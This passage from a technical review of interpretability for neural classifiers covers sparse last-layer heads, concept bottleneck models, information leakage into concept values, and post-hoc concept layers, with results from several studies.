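Wong and colleagues ran one such check on movie reviews. They took a sentence that the model judged positive, found a feature that one of its words activated, and swapped that word for one that pushed the same feature the other way. Replacing "marvel" with "failure" in one review lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.31. Such swaps reversed the sparse head's answer 73.1% of the time and the original head's 52.2%, so what they learned from the sparse head carried over only partly to the original model.

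The data used for refitting also shapes the new head. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studied this with dense heads. In one of its datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The researchers kept the backbone's features the same and varied how many exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, the refitting data contained. The refitted head did better than ordinary training on its worst group of images only when the refitting data was more balanced across groups than the original training data, and it did worse when the refitting data was less balanced.

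How the features are prepared also affects which ones a linear head uses. If two standardised neurons have a correlation of 0.9, their activations have a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which both rise together, but only 0.1 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls. A head using the second direction incurs 19 times the L2 penalty to produce the same spread of scores. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) shows that an L2 penalty therefore biases heads towards high-variance directions, which often carry misleading cues such as the background.

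Standardising leaves the correlations in place, so this preference remains. Whitening also removes the correlations, and it made heads more robust to misleading cues on standard tests. But it would be awkward for a sparse head, because a whitened feature is generally a mixture of many neurons. Even a short list of whitened features would then depend on many neurons.

### The toxic-comment classifier

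Wong and colleagues' most useful finding with a sparse head was that the retrained toxic-comment classifier had learned to treat identity words, such as the names of religions, as signs of a harmless comment. The first version had the opposite bias, and its developers had needed comments labelled by identity group to measure it. Sparse heads made both biases visible without such labels.

For each feature in a sparse head, Wong and colleagues estimated how much each word raised or lowered it, averaged the estimates over many sentences, and listed the words with the strongest effects. In the first model, identity words made up 27% of the words listed for features that indicated toxicity. This association was harder to see in the same model's original head, where identity words made up only 7.5% of the words listed even for the ten features with the largest weights.

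In the "debiased" model, identity words no longer stood out as evidence of toxicity. They made up 43% of the words for features that indicated a harmless comment. Abuse that named a religious group might therefore get past the filter.

This hypothesis concerned the model with the sparse head, but the researchers tested it on both heads. They took comments that the sparse version had correctly flagged as toxic and added the word "christianity" at the end. The sparse version then called 74.4% of them harmless, and the original debiased model called 62.2% harmless. The bias was therefore also present in the model that people were actually using, though it was weaker than in the sparse version.

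The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the examples that Wong and colleagues print started at scores of 0.51 or 0.52. These are just above the threshold of 0.5, so a small change was enough to reverse the answer. The sparse head was also less accurate than the original on this model, at 87.59% compared with 91.61%. Still, this is a sensible way to use a sparse head, since it pointed to a possible problem and a direct test on the original model then settled whether the problem was there.

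### Should a short readout surprise anyone?

A short readout is easiest to find at a network's last layer, because training adjusts the backbone until a weighted sum of its features separates the classes. With two classes, the head needs only one number that is high for one class and low for the other, so any neuron that tracks this number can be used to predict the class. The five sentiment features may be close to five noisy copies of "this review is positive". If so, they would show that the backbone separates positive reviews from negative ones, but not how it does so.

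A stronger version of this argument relies on neural collapse, in which long training draws the features of all examples in a class towards a single point. If collapse were complete, the last layer would only have to separate one point per class, and a few neurons might be enough. Hill and colleagues tested for collapse by measuring the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages, which would be near zero if collapse had occurred. They trained ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT on two text datasets, and the ratio did not approach zero in a normal training run or in one three times as long. This does not rule out collapse elsewhere, because all four tasks have only two or three classes and the networks had been pretrained on other data. But we can't assume that collapse is the reason sparse heads work.

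Tasks with many classes are a harder test. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used Wong and colleagues' solver to fit heads with only five features per class on a ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 58.0% on ImageNet and from 86.6% to 78.0% on the 200 bird species. Different classes used different features, so someone who wanted to understand the whole classifier would have to interpret 1,627 features for ImageNet and 809 for the birds.

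### Training the features to fit a short head

Retraining the backbone recovers much of the lost accuracy. *QPM* selects 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class, using an optimiser that searches for features that correlate with their classes and do not duplicate one another. Each class has a weight of 1 on its five features and 0 on the rest, so its score is the sum of those five. The researchers then fix this assignment and retrain the backbone to suit it. The retrained model reached 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about 16 points more than the five-feature head on the unchanged network.

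Fifty features can distinguish 1,000 classes with five features per class because there are more than two million ways to choose five from fifty. On ImageNet, each feature is used for 100 classes on average, so it can't simply detect a single class. Norrenbrock and colleagues had used a similar design in *Take 5* and kept between 97% and 100% of the ordinary network's accuracy on four datasets.

These results show that a network can work with a very short last layer after retraining, which creates the features that make this possible. They leave open whether an ordinary network already has such a layer.

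Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, come closer to using a network as it is. They kept the backbone frozen. It was DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels. With 50 features and five per species, their system identified 88.3% of birds correctly, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary linear head on all 768 DINOv2 features. (The developers note that their ordinary head scores below the figure published with DINOv2, because the earlier evaluation used more of the network's outputs.)

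But the 50 features are outputs of a small trained network between the frozen DINOv2 backbone and the head, not neurons of DINOv2 itself. Adding layers to this network greatly improved the sparse head's accuracy but made no measurable difference to a dense head's. The backbone evidently contained the information needed to tell the species apart, but it took further training to put that information into 50 usable features.

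### Four neurons out of 32

The clearest case of a short readout with nothing added comes from a much smaller network. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a classifier on Colored-MNIST to separate handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and colour offered a shortcut because 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green.

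Li and colleagues then froze the backbone, which ended in 32 neurons, and refitted the last layer twice with an L1 penalty, once to predict the digit group and once to predict the colour. The digit head used only three neurons, and the colour head used only one, which was not among those three. They take this as support for their hypothesis that networks develop separate subnetworks for separate features.

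This result fits the idea that ordinary networks contain small, meaningful layers, since the neurons are few and each has an obvious name. But the task involves only two properties with two values each, and colour is among the easiest properties to detect. The L1 penalty also makes the neurons look more neatly divided between properties than they are. If five neurons encoded colour, the penalty would tend to keep the best one and drop the rest, so a zero weight does not show that a neuron lacks information about colour.

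The refitted heads also do not show which neurons the original classifier used. To find that out, researchers would have to remove the colour neuron and see whether the original head stopped confusing red with low digits. The same caution applies to sparse probes, which look for concepts inside language models using a similar linear readout from a few neurons.

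## Does a concept's value carry only that concept?

A readable head explains an answer only if each input represents only the concept it is named after. Leakage violates this condition by adding other information to a concept's value. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of leakage. A value can carry extra information about the answer or about the other concepts.

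### A second fact in the decimals

Suppose a model has to tell Wilson's Warblers from Magnolia Warblers, and its only concept is "has a yellow belly". Both species have yellow bellies, so the true value is always 1, and a head that receives only the true value has to guess. But the Magnolia Warbler also has black streaks on its underparts, which the concept doesn't cover. If the backbone reports 0.9 for streaked birds and 0.6 for plain ones, this invented head gets every photograph right:

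Magnolia Warbler score = 10 × (yellow belly) − 7.5

The score is 1.5 for streaked birds and −1.5 for plain ones, and the model answers "Magnolia Warbler" when the score is above zero. The yellow-belly concept also appears correct for every bird, since both of its values are above 0.5. But if a birdwatcher sees that a Wilson's Warbler has a yellow belly and raises the value from 0.6 to 1, the score rises to 2.5 and the model changes its correct answer to "Magnolia Warbler".

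Joint training rewards this kind of code. Suppose both losses are cross-entropies, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A model that always outputs 1 for the concept has no concept loss, but it has to guess the species, so its task loss is about 0.69. With the code, the task loss falls to 0.20 and the concept loss rises to 0.31. The total, L_Y + λ·L_C, is lower with the code whenever λ is below about 1.6. Raising λ makes the code smaller but doesn't remove the incentive. With a steeper head, concept values of 0.99 and 0.95 can encode the same information with a tenth of the concept loss.

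Sequential training doesn't reward the backbone for encoding extra information in its concept estimates, but those estimates still vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. If streaks slightly lower the predicted probability that a belly is yellow, the head can use that difference to predict the class. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to such "soft" values between 0 and 1, and credits Mahinpei and colleagues with finding leakage in sequentially trained models in 2021.

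### The early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training knee x-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each model with a head that received the radiologists' true rating of that concept. A model that relied only on the concept should do about as well as this head.

The heads with true ratings had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.441 of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network. A single value meant to represent one clinical sign therefore carried most of the network's information about the disease. The independent models' errors were close to those of the heads with true ratings. The sequential models had slightly lower errors than those heads on nine of the ten concepts, which is consistent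 with weaker leakage.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to mark the pixels that most affected the bird models' predictions. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. This happened with independent training too, so the task loss can't be the only cause. The researchers cautioned that saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

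Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) later tested this more directly in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. In images from CUB, the standard bird dataset, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept names. In a concept embedding model, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using the blurred parts even though its concept values barely changed.

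This is partly caused by the labels. With majority-voted attributes, a model can predict every concept by recognising the species, even when the relevant part is out of view. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that computes each concept value from a small patch of the photograph, so they could see which patch it used. With majority-voted labels, the patch was near the head for 80% of head concepts, but near the body for only 18% of body concepts. The model was mostly recognising body, wing and tail concepts from the head. With each photograph's own labels, the figures were 59% and 46%.

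They also measured how well the concept labels alone could identify species. Classifiers given each photograph's own true labels identified at most 37.5% of the birds, while a joint bottleneck trained on the same labels reached 58.2%. Some of this gap may be legitimate, since only one person labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels leave out visual detail. But joint training also had the effect expected from the warbler example. When the researchers added joint training to their patch-based model, with majority-voted labels, the species accuracy they could recover from the concept values rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

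Separately trained models can encode the extra information in similar ways. In another experiment on birds, a researcher trained two joint bottlenecks from the same pretrained image network and fed each one's concept values to the other's head. Accuracy hardly changed. Models trained from scratch did not share an encoding, so the similarity probably comes from the pretrained features. The extra information tended to be in concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present, whose values would otherwise be uninformative. A shared encoding might be easier to look for, but it also means that swapping heads between models won't reveal the leakage.

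### Why predicting a concept does not create a bottleneck

The concept loss trains each unit to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for encoding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the concept layer is therefore not a bottleneck. In the extreme, a single unit could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

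They express the missing requirement in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Ordinary concept training increases I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), where Zⱼ is the value of unit j and Cⱼ is its concept. A true bottleneck would also need

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

where X is the input. Once we know whether the belly is yellow, the unit's value should tell us nothing more about the photograph. The warbler model fails this condition, because the belly is always yellow and the value still reveals the streaks.

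Almudévar and colleagues enforce the condition with an extra loss. For each image, the backbone computes an average value for the unit and adds random noise with a variance of 1. A second function predicts the unit's value from the true concept alone, as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The loss measures how far apart these two distributions are, which reduces to the squared distance between the backbone's average and 3 or −3. A weight, γ, sets the strength of this loss. It pushes the values for streaked and plain yellow birds toward 3, and the noise obscures any small difference that remains.

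To test this, the researchers left some properties out of the concept lists. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the concept layer removed, beyond what the concepts themselves explained. This share appears as "leaked" in the table. In the first task, the model names an object's shape using concepts that mostly describe other things.

| Model | Objects: leaked | Objects: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leaked | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: leaked | Birds: accuracy |
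|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Bottleneck with the strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The object task supports their argument well. The standard bottleneck predicted the shape almost perfectly, although the concepts alone allow only about 25% accuracy. It also kept some information about the object's vertical position, which did not help with the task.

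The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and on birds the improvement was not much larger than the variation between training runs. The researchers acknowledge that removing all the extra information from varied images remains difficult. Even so, models with a weak or moderate penalty responded best to corrections on CIFAR-10 and birds, where correcting many concepts sometimes increased the standard bottleneck's error. On animals, where little information leaked in the first place, all the designs responded about equally.

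### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy does not detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on simple 3D shapes, both of which predicted every concept correctly. When the researchers set every concept to its exact true value, one model was as accurate as a head trained on true concepts, and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate.

A drop in accuracy on this correction test is convincing evidence of leakage, but a good result doesn't rule leakage out. The test is least reliable for concept embedding models, which are trained with corrections. On bird data and one synthetic dataset, the researchers found that the vector for a concept's true state could carry more information about the answer than the vector for its false state. Correcting the concept then also gives the head extra information about the answer, so leakage can make corrections look effective.

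An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses small networks to predict each concept from the value of every other concept, and compares the results with those obtained from the true concepts. It can detect extra information about other concepts but not about the answer. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, the score was well above zero even for independently trained models with strict yes-or-no concept values, which they treat as free of leakage. It also varied so much between repeated measurements that it often could not distinguish models with different amounts of leakage.

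They proposed two replacements. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted value, cᵢ the true one, y the answer and H(y) the total uncertainty about the answer. If the two warblers are equally common, the true concept gives no information about the species and the predicted value gives all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum. The second score does the same for pairs of concepts. Across eight datasets, the first score's correlation with the accuracy lost after full correction was between 0.49 and 0.84, while the older measure's was between −0.06 and 0.82.

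Because these scores measure one or two concepts at a time, they can miss information spread across many. They also miss information that bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports scores of 0.0017 and 0.0000 for a model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts. The reduction in uncertainty estimates the leakage:

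I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

On synthetic data, the estimate fell as the researchers reduced the leakage, but it also depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which the true quantity cannot be. On the standard bird data, majority-voted attributes already determine the species, so H(y | c) is zero and the leakage has to come out as zero, whatever the values contain.

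Saralajew and colleagues ran a simpler test, similar to the warbler example. They trained a linear classifier to predict the species from a model's concept values, then repeated this after rounding each value to yes or no. With each photograph's own labels, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1% for a joint bottleneck and from 52.2% to 38.8% for a concept embedding model, because it removed information about the species that was in the decimals. The concept embedding model's own head reached 67.5%, about 15 points more than the classifier trained on unrounded values, because the model's vectors contained information that was missing from its listed probabilities.

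None of these tests shows whether the concepts' names matter, which researchers check by substituting random concepts.

### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to look for causes of leakage. It fell as they raised λ but levelled off above zero. Models that passed logits to the head leaked more than models that passed probabilities. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

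A linear head also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the answer depended nonlinearly on the concepts. For example, a linear head can't express the rule "exactly one of these two signs is present", but a jointly trained backbone can compute the result and encode it in the concept values. The head then looks simple because the backbone has computed part of the answer. This may explain why Koh and colleagues' knee models responded less well to corrections when they had a linear head.

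### Hard values, independent training and penalties

One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the head uses it, as Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. Both 0.6 and 0.9 then become 1, which removes the warbler code. In the bird experiments in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, joint training reached 70.8% accuracy with soft values and 65.0% with hard ones. The hard model improved slowly over the first few corrections but reached high accuracy after many, while the soft model's accuracy dipped partway through. Predicting each hard concept from the ones before it raised accuracy to 76.1%, but this is the slow method that Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared with their own.

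Hard values can still carry information beyond their own concepts. A jointly trained network could output "red crown" for every Magnolia Warbler, which would pass information about the streaks to the head but reduce concept accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues report that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage with hard values, though less of it. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the values on bird data with majority-voted labels, the species accuracy they could recover fell by less than one percentage point, because the pattern of yes and no values was enough to identify the species.

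Independent training prevents the head from learning a code because the head is trained only on true concept labels. In the same bird comparison, it gave 63.9% accuracy with soft values and 64.4% with hard ones. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that it may be the only training scheme that achieves the goals of concept bottlenecks. But it does not make the backbone use the right part of the bird to predict each concept.

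Penalizing extra information has lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in another. Almudévar and colleagues' strongest penalty lowered accuracy, as expected when removing information that helps with the answer. The penalty in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* raised accuracy on birds from 70.8% to 72.7% and reduced the Oracle Impurity Score from 4.69 to 2.01. This penalty limits all information about the image in the concept layer, including information that belongs to the concepts.

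Two findings give reason to doubt that less leakage explains the gain in accuracy. Parisini and colleagues found the impurity score unreliable, and the penalty's developers found that some standard bottlenecks retained less information about the image than the penalised versions. The penalty may instead raise accuracy by improving training. A more targeted penalty, in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), lowered concepts-task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. It also reduced leakage between concepts, which it did not directly target.

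### Is some leakage the price of accuracy?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are rarely complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must either accept more errors or get the missing information some other way. He calls leakage "benign" when it meets two conditions:

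- *Sufficiency:* the extra part of the representation, R, holds all the information about the answer that the image contains and the concepts lack. In symbols, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- *Localisation:* the information that each concept adds about the answer sits in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

A declared residual channel is a natural way to aim for both, since the extra information no longer has to go into the decimal values of the named units. The language model Steerling-8B also uses one. Like Marcou and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong answers after corrections, but his loss, L_int, applies when all the concepts have their true values.

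He tested this on birds with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units. Accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck without the extra units. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts raised the accuracy of both. For each species, the two models had on average 4.31 of their five largest weights in common, almost as many as two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01.

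These results are good evidence that a model with a residual channel can remain accurate and correctable, but weaker evidence that it remains interpretable. Hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh the largest five, as they did in the original sentiment classifier that Wong and colleagues studied. The unnamed units must also account for much of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can give only a partial explanation. That is true if the explanation is meant to cover why a bird belongs to a species. But a strict bottleneck computes its answer only from its concept values, so those values explain why the model gave that answer, even when the answer is wrong.

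In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting such models can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that his conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the head. The paper's experiments are therefore the more important challenge, since they test the loss he recommends for the head.

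Verghese and colleagues trained models with residual channels on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting every attribute reduced the loss on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction. This was more common when the concept set left out more information about the species. The researchers suggest that the head learns to use the concept values and the residual together, including their errors, so correcting only some values can produce a combination it hasn't learned to handle.

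They then added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Most of the harm was already small with L_int alone, where the largest rise in loss within an order averaged 0.0054. With both losses, it averaged 0.0004. These figures are averages over many photographs, though, so the harm to a single prediction could be much larger. A user who stops after correcting two or three concepts is also more exposed to this harm than one who corrects them all.

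Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover, and the model might encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the evidence about spread too. With a working residual channel, the grade could keep its ordinary meaning, and the doctor would know that the recommendation also depends on information outside the named concepts. When the concept list is incomplete, this is better than hiding that information in a named value. Developers should still report the model's accuracy without the channel, so that users know how much of its performance the named concepts can support.

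## Can an ordinary trained network be given a concept layer afterwards?

Most tasks have no concept labels, and few people can afford to retrain a large network just to add a concept layer. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids most of this expense. It leaves the trained backbone unchanged, computes concept values from the backbone's features, and trains a new head on those values. The converted network is often nearly as accurate as the original, but it is much less certain that its concept values measure what their names suggest.

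### Turning features into concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a network in three steps:

1. *Find a direction for each concept.* For "stripes", they use the linear-classifier method described earlier, with 50 pictures that have stripes and 50 that don't.
2. *Project the features onto each direction.* For features h and a concept direction vᵢ, the concept's value is (h · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖².
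3. *Fit a sparse head.* The elastic net finds a few weights per class on the concept values, while the backbone and the directions stay fixed.

The pictures in the first step can come from a different dataset than the task's, so nobody has to label the training data with concepts. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, no concept pictures are needed. CLIP's text encoder maps phrases into the same space as images, so its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for that concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took such phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a cat has whiskers".

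The table gives their results. The skin-lesion columns show the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one (guessing gives 0.5).

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 61.2% | 0.963 | 0.821 |
| Concepts from labelled pictures | 77.7% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 0.947 | 0.736 |
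| Concepts from CLIP text | 83.3% | 60.0% | – | – | – |
| Labelled pictures, with residual | 87.1% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 0.962 | 0.801 |
| CLIP text, with residual | 87.4% | 69.1% | – | – | – |

On the first skin dataset, a concept layer built from eight signs that dermatologists use almost matched the original network. On the second, the score fell substantially, from 0.821 to 0.736, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as a match too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, using their 170 general-purpose visual concepts lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

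The residual version recovers most of what the concepts lose. After fitting the concept head, the researchers freeze it and add a second linear head, r, that reads all the original features:

score = (concept head's score) + r(h)

Adding r restores the accuracy, as expected, since r could classify the images by itself. The concept weights stay the same, but they no longer account for the whole answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that r mainly changed answers that the concept head had got wrong, though they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. A user can still switch r off to see how well the concepts do alone.

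### Asking a language model for concepts

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the choice of concepts and made the method work with any backbone. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly ever detected in the training images.

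Next, they used CLIP to score every training image against every remaining phrase. They then trained a linear layer on the backbone's features so that each unit's values rose and fell with CLIP's scores for one phrase. They discarded units whose values matched those scores poorly on held-out images. Finally, they fitted a sparse head with 25 to 35 weights per class, and the trained model runs without CLIP.

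The model from Oikarinen and colleagues was the first concept bottleneck to work on all of ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network. On CIFAR-100 it reached 65.13% compared with 70.10%, and on birds 74.31% compared with 76.70%. Oikarinen and colleagues report a much higher accuracy for the original bird network than Yuksekgonul and colleagues do, so the two sets of bird results are not comparable. Many of the weights look sensible. For example, "citrus fruit" counts towards both "orange" and "lemon", and colour concepts separate the two.

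Equally sparse heads fitted directly to the unnamed features were slightly more accurate than those fitted to the concept layer on ImageNet (74.35%) and birds (75.96%), but clearly less accurate on CIFAR-100 (58.34%). So the concept layer can make a sparse head more accurate, even though it adds no information about the image.

### The linearity problem

None of these accuracies shows that the names matter. The concept layer multiplies the features h by a matrix W_c, and the head multiplies the result by another matrix, W_F. Together they compute

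W_F(W_c h) = (W_F W_c)h

which is a single linear map of the features, just like an ordinary head.

Suppose a backbone has two features, and its original head scores a class as 3h₁ − h₂. Someone adds two meaningless concepts, "jurisprudence" = h₁ + h₂ and "fifth" = h₁ − h₂. A new head can then use

score = 1 × (jurisprudence) + 2 × (fifth) = 3h₁ − h₂

This reproduces the original score exactly, and the explanation would be that the image contains a lot of jurisprudence.

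Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version of this. Take a backbone with d features and a concept layer of k random directions. For any linear classifier with weights w, the best head on the random layer has an expected squared error of at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, where λ_max is the largest variance of the features along any direction. Once k reaches d, the error is zero. The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as its backbone has features. If its concept directions span the feature space, a dense head on them could therefore copy the original head, whatever the concepts were called.

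Real networks behave much as the theorem predicts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, then words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. A text encoder produces a vector for any string, so even nonsense gives the concept layer scores to learn. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet was above 85% with both sets of concepts, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary linear head.

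Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random directions instead of concept words. On CIFAR-100, concept layers with real names did only slightly better than random layers of the same size. The researchers also show that fewer than d directions can be enough if the features of real images occupy only an m-dimensional subspace, because a head can then generally recover the features exactly from m random directions. This fits the earlier finding that a random fifth of a wide layer's neurons can do nearly as well as the whole layer.

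Tapli and colleagues propose making the concept predictor nonlinear by adding a hidden layer with a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. On the 100-class task, this model reached 85.47% accuracy with relevant concepts. Meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, which implies the model still reached roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The fix is only partial because the ReLU comes before the concept values, so the layer that produces those values and the head that uses them are still two linear maps in a row.

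### Counting the effective concepts

A random layer can copy an ordinary head only if the new head combines many of its units. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the head) / (number of classes)

They set it to five, few enough for a person to check.

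They also designed a concept layer to work at this limit. As in the label-free method, a language model lists visual features for each class. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, then searches the training images for these features and draws boxes around those it finds. The concept layer learns from these detections and from crops of the boxes, which teach it to recognise a feature without its surroundings.

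| Accuracy with five effective concepts | CIFAR-10, CLIP backbone | Birds, CLIP backbone | Birds, backbone trained on birds | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.6% | 25.4% | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free concepts | 84.1% | 31.4% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| Concepts from the object detector | 88.6% | 60.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The limit exposes meaningless concepts in three of the four columns. In the fourth, random directions beat the label-free concepts by 15 points. The backbone in that column had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so even a random mixture of its features probably carries a good deal of information about the species. A low NEC is therefore a useful control only alongside the random baseline for the same backbone.

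The detector's concepts beat the random baseline everywhere, but this does not prove they match their names. Grounding DINO searches each image only for the features on the list for that image's class. If the language model lists "red eye" for one cowbird species but omits it for another species with red eyes, every photograph of the second species gets the label "no red eye". The unit then learns something closer to "belongs to a species with 'red eye' on its list". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) identifies this as a remaining source of leakage.

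A low NEC does make short explanations more accurate. Many systems display only the five concepts that contributed most to an answer. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class on bird classification, 49% of the label-free model's answers changed, compared with 0.12% of their own model's. The small change in their model was almost guaranteed, because its head had only about five weights per class to begin with.

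### Right answers from wrong concepts

Since accuracy can't show whether concepts are right, researchers have to compare them with labels from people. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) first checked the machine-made labels. They measured precision, which falls when a model reports concepts that are absent, and recall, which falls when it misses concepts that are present. On birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On simple computer-generated 3D shapes, its precision was 0.18 and its recall 0.64, while CLIP scored about 0.3 on both. Because a shape's colour is a simple concept, the researchers suspect that these images are too unlike the ones the models learned from.

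Bad concept labels need not hurt the final answer. *Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), compared a label-free model with a bottleneck trained on expert labels, using the same list of concepts for both. The label-free model identified bird species almost as well, scoring 0.67 against 0.69 on a scale up to 1. But its concept values were slightly worse than guessing at separating pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Their average AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.45, compared with 0.97 for the expert-trained concepts.

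Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for the causes in a synthetic dataset where they knew every concept's true value. Each picture shows one object, and the task is to identify which of 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture it has. They tested each concept layer with two heads, one fitted to the layer's output in the usual way and one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into answers.

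| Training data for the concept layer | Concepts right | Answers right, fitted head | Answers right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different pictures, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

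The fitted head was nearly perfect every time because it learned to compensate for the concept layer's errors. The correct rule is fixed, so those errors lower its accuracy.

The second row shows what can happen when concept examples come from another dataset, as they did in most of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments. Stripes in abstract patterns may produce different features from stripes on a small object, so a direction learned from one can fail on the other. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest checking for this by training a classifier to distinguish the two sets of pictures by their features. The better the classifier separated the two sets, the more errors the concept layer made on the new pictures (correlation above 0.9). This check needs no concept labels for the task.

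The last three rows show that the kind of label error matters more than the number of errors. The researchers derive that labels pull a concept's direction away from the right one in proportion to

average of (machine label − true label) × (features)

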